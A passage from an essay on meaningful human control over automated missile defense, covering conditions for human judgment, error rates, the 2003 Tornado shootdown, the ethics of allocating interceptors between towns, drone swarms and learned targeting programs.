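4. Someone could revise the rule when it went wrong or the situation changed.
5. Someone could stop the launch, with enough information and time to have a reason to.

If the first four hold but the fifth does not, people have judged the class but not the individual engagement. Firing may still be right, such as when a cruise missile appears at the horizon 25 seconds from a ship. But the commander should then say openly that the decision was made in advance, and should not rely on a crew member to catch mistakes.

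The error rate is the hardest condition to meet. If software makes no mistakes in n trials, then at 95% confidence its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. In the earlier Iraq example, wrong labels had to be rarer than one in 450,000 friendly flights. Showing this from records alone would take about 1.35 million flights without an error, or more than two and a half years of flying at the pace of that war. The people who set the rules will therefore often have to rely partly on simulation.

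A time limit on an authorization helps only if someone reconsiders the authorization when it expires. Suppose the software mislabels one friendly flight in 20,000, and 100 pass each day. The expected number of mistaken launches is 0.15 under a 30-day authorization and 0.005 under a one-day authorization. If commanders approve 30 one-day authorizations in a row without reconsidering them, the expected total is again 0.15.

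Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two further conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. *Tracing* requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in the system's design or operation who understands what it can do and appreciates their moral responsibility for its effects.

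Tracking covers a problem the five conditions can miss. A rule that treats a missing transponder reply as strong evidence of hostility may be bounded, revisable and easy to stop, yet it responds partly to broken transponders, which are no reason to shoot anyone. Tracing covers cases where no one person both understood the risk and accepted responsibility for it. This may happen when an engineer understands the software, a general signs the rules and a lieutenant sits at the console.

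### Three cases

The table shows how the five conditions apply to a missile that fits the rule, an aircraft that the software misidentifies as a missile, and a raid in which the assignment program leaves a town undefended.

| Condition | Missile that fits the rule | Aircraft misread as a missile | Town left undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Yes | Only if someone compared the criteria with friendly flight paths | The shortage, yes; this town, only if someone tested such raids |
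| Error rates | Yes, if tests covered this type | Often unknown, because the error is rare | The program may have made no error |
| Limits in time and place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revision | Yes | Yes, but perhaps only after a loss | Yes, by changing the values or the goal |
| Stopping the launch | Yes, during the countdown | Only if the crew has reason to doubt the label | There is no launch to stop |

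#### A missile that fits the rule

Suppose a ballistic missile is falling toward a port, and the software shows the track to the crew for five seconds before firing two interceptors. A person considering this missile alone would also fire, so the advance rule and a fresh judgment lead to the same decision. The engagement counts as human judgment if the tests were sound and the crew could have acted within the five seconds.

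Whether an advance rule amounted to human judgment over an engagement cannot depend on the object having been a missile, because nobody at the console could be sure that it was. If friendly aircraft sometimes produce the same track, the rule carried the same risk of hitting one even when the target turned out to be a missile. The engagement clearly meets the standard only when the track has features that no aircraft could produce, such as a path that began in space.

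#### An aircraft misread as a missile

The 2003 Tornado shootdown fails the test, even though the crew followed its rules. The people who set the rules could have foreseen that a returning aircraft might meet their criteria, but they had no adequate measure of how often this would happen. The crew had little reason to question the software's hostile label. The software also failed the tracking condition, because a friendly aircraft could produce the signs that the software treated as hostile.

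Responsibility lies mainly with the people who chose the broad criteria and accepted the poor identification equipment. Devitt uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a soldier who is blamed for a system that gave them little real control. Investigators who look only at who let the launch proceed will tend to put the last operator in that position. An operator who ignored clear contrary evidence would still be partly responsible.

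#### A raid that leaves a town undefended

In the third case, the software may have identified every missile correctly and calculated the best assignment, but there are too few interceptors. The program concentrates them where they save the most value, which left three of ten places with none in the earlier example. More accurate sensors would not solve this problem. Somebody has to decide whom to protect, and the program's goal and values already contain an answer.

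In a variation on the earlier example, the two air bases become towns of 60,000 and 40,000 people, each facing three missiles. The defense again has six interceptors, each with an illustrative kill probability of 0.7, and a town is safe only if no missile reaches it.

| Plan | Chance that the larger town is safe | Chance that the smaller town is safe | People safe on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shot at every missile | 34% | 34% | 34,300 |
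| All six shots for the larger town | 75% | 0% | 45,200 |
| A coin toss for all six shots | 38% | 38% | 37,700 |

A program that maximizes the number of people safe will always defend the larger town in raids like this one, which leaves the smaller town no chance. Tossing a coin to decide which town to defend gives both an equal chance, and a better one than spreading the shots evenly, but on average it leaves 7,500 fewer people safe than always defending the larger town. Reasonable people disagree about whether equal chances justify that loss. Using population figures as the towns' values settles the question in favour of the larger total.

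Existing safeguards are poorly suited to cases where no interceptor is fired at a missile. A crew can veto a proposed launch, but here it sees only a missile with no launch countdown. Directive 3000.09 defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against something that commanders did not intend to target, so not firing at a missile doesn't count as one. The UN talks are likewise about weapons that select and engage targets.

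Responsibility continues after launch. Devitt argues that commanders must answer for both what their systems do and what they fail to do, and gives the example of an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded ship it could have helped. If a town is left undefended, the people who approved the goal and the values are responsible, provided they knew this could happen. If the commander approved only a ranking and an engineer turned it into numbers, responsibility cannot be traced to either of them, because the engineer had no authority to choose between towns and the commander did not know that the choice had been made.

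The fifth condition therefore needs a counterpart for threats that get no shot. The software should list the places it would leave undefended as prominently as the launches, and someone with authority should be able to order a different allocation. In a fast raid there may be no time for this. The authority responsible for both towns then has to approve the principle for choosing what to defend beforehand, after seeing examples of whom it would leave unprotected, so that a battery commander does not have to invent one during the attack.

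### When nobody is aboard the target

Missile defense avoids one of the main objections to autonomous weapons, because a correct hit on a missile or drone does not kill the target's operator. Deveraux discusses a swarm of small drones that would protect a unit by flying into enemy drones. A commander who loses a drone in such a fight has lost an expendable machine, and rightly treats that differently from losing a life.

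People remain at risk in other ways. A target identified as a drone may be a piloted light aircraft. Debris or an intact warhead may fall on people who were not under the original flight path, and an interceptor used on one drone is unavailable for a missile heading elsewhere. The moral question is then more about who bears the danger when the machine fires, misses or does not fire than about whether it may kill its target.

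Supervision still matters for the same reason. In Deveraux's example, an operator would watch the swarm on a tablet but could leave it to run alone if the unit was about to be overrun. He notes that telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones may be difficult, especially under electronic attack. An operator who left the swarm alone would give up the ability to stop an engagement when mistakes were more likely. An order that permits this should also keep friendly aircraft out of the area, or specify when the swarm must stop.

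### Whether learned assignment makes foresight harder

Fixed rules can also produce surprises, as with the interacting Aegis statements and the optimizer's sensitivity to one extra missile per place, but a rule-setter can work out why they happen. In the earlier three-threat example, the least valuable threat gets no shot once its value falls below 1.8, and an official can see that threshold before approving the values.

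A learned program usually has no such threshold. Its choices come from a large set of trained numbers, so the rule-setter mostly has to run examples and see what it does. If the program never leaves a certain town undefended in 3,000 simulated raids, the true rate of its doing so is probably below one in 1,000, but only for raids like those in the simulator.

The program's own confidence is a poor substitute. Devitt describes a vehicle whose sensor reports 95% confidence that an enemy truck is ahead, when the object is a cardboard cut-out made to fool it. The figure measures how well the image fits what the model learned, and it can stay high when conditions have changed. Comparing readings from several kinds of sensor helps, unless the enemy can deceive them all.

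Directive 3000.09 calls for technology that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Deveraux doubts that this will always be possible with machine learning and suggests relying more on audits after an engagement. Such audits help people revise a rule and assign responsibility, but they come too late to help anyone foresee what would happen in the engagement that prompted them.

Learned assignment therefore makes foresight harder, but a commander can limit the problem by placing fixed rules around the program. A separate check could block any launch in a "weapons hold" zone, cap the number of shots at each threat, and reject any plan that leaves a listed town undefended while interceptors that could protect it go to lower-priority targets. The commander can foresee those limits even without being able to predict the assignment within them. But no such limit can protect every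 listed town when there are too few interceptors. If the learned program then selects which town to leave undefended, and nobody can explain why it selected that one, the people who approved the program have not judged that particular case or, in any useful sense, the class of cases it belongs to.
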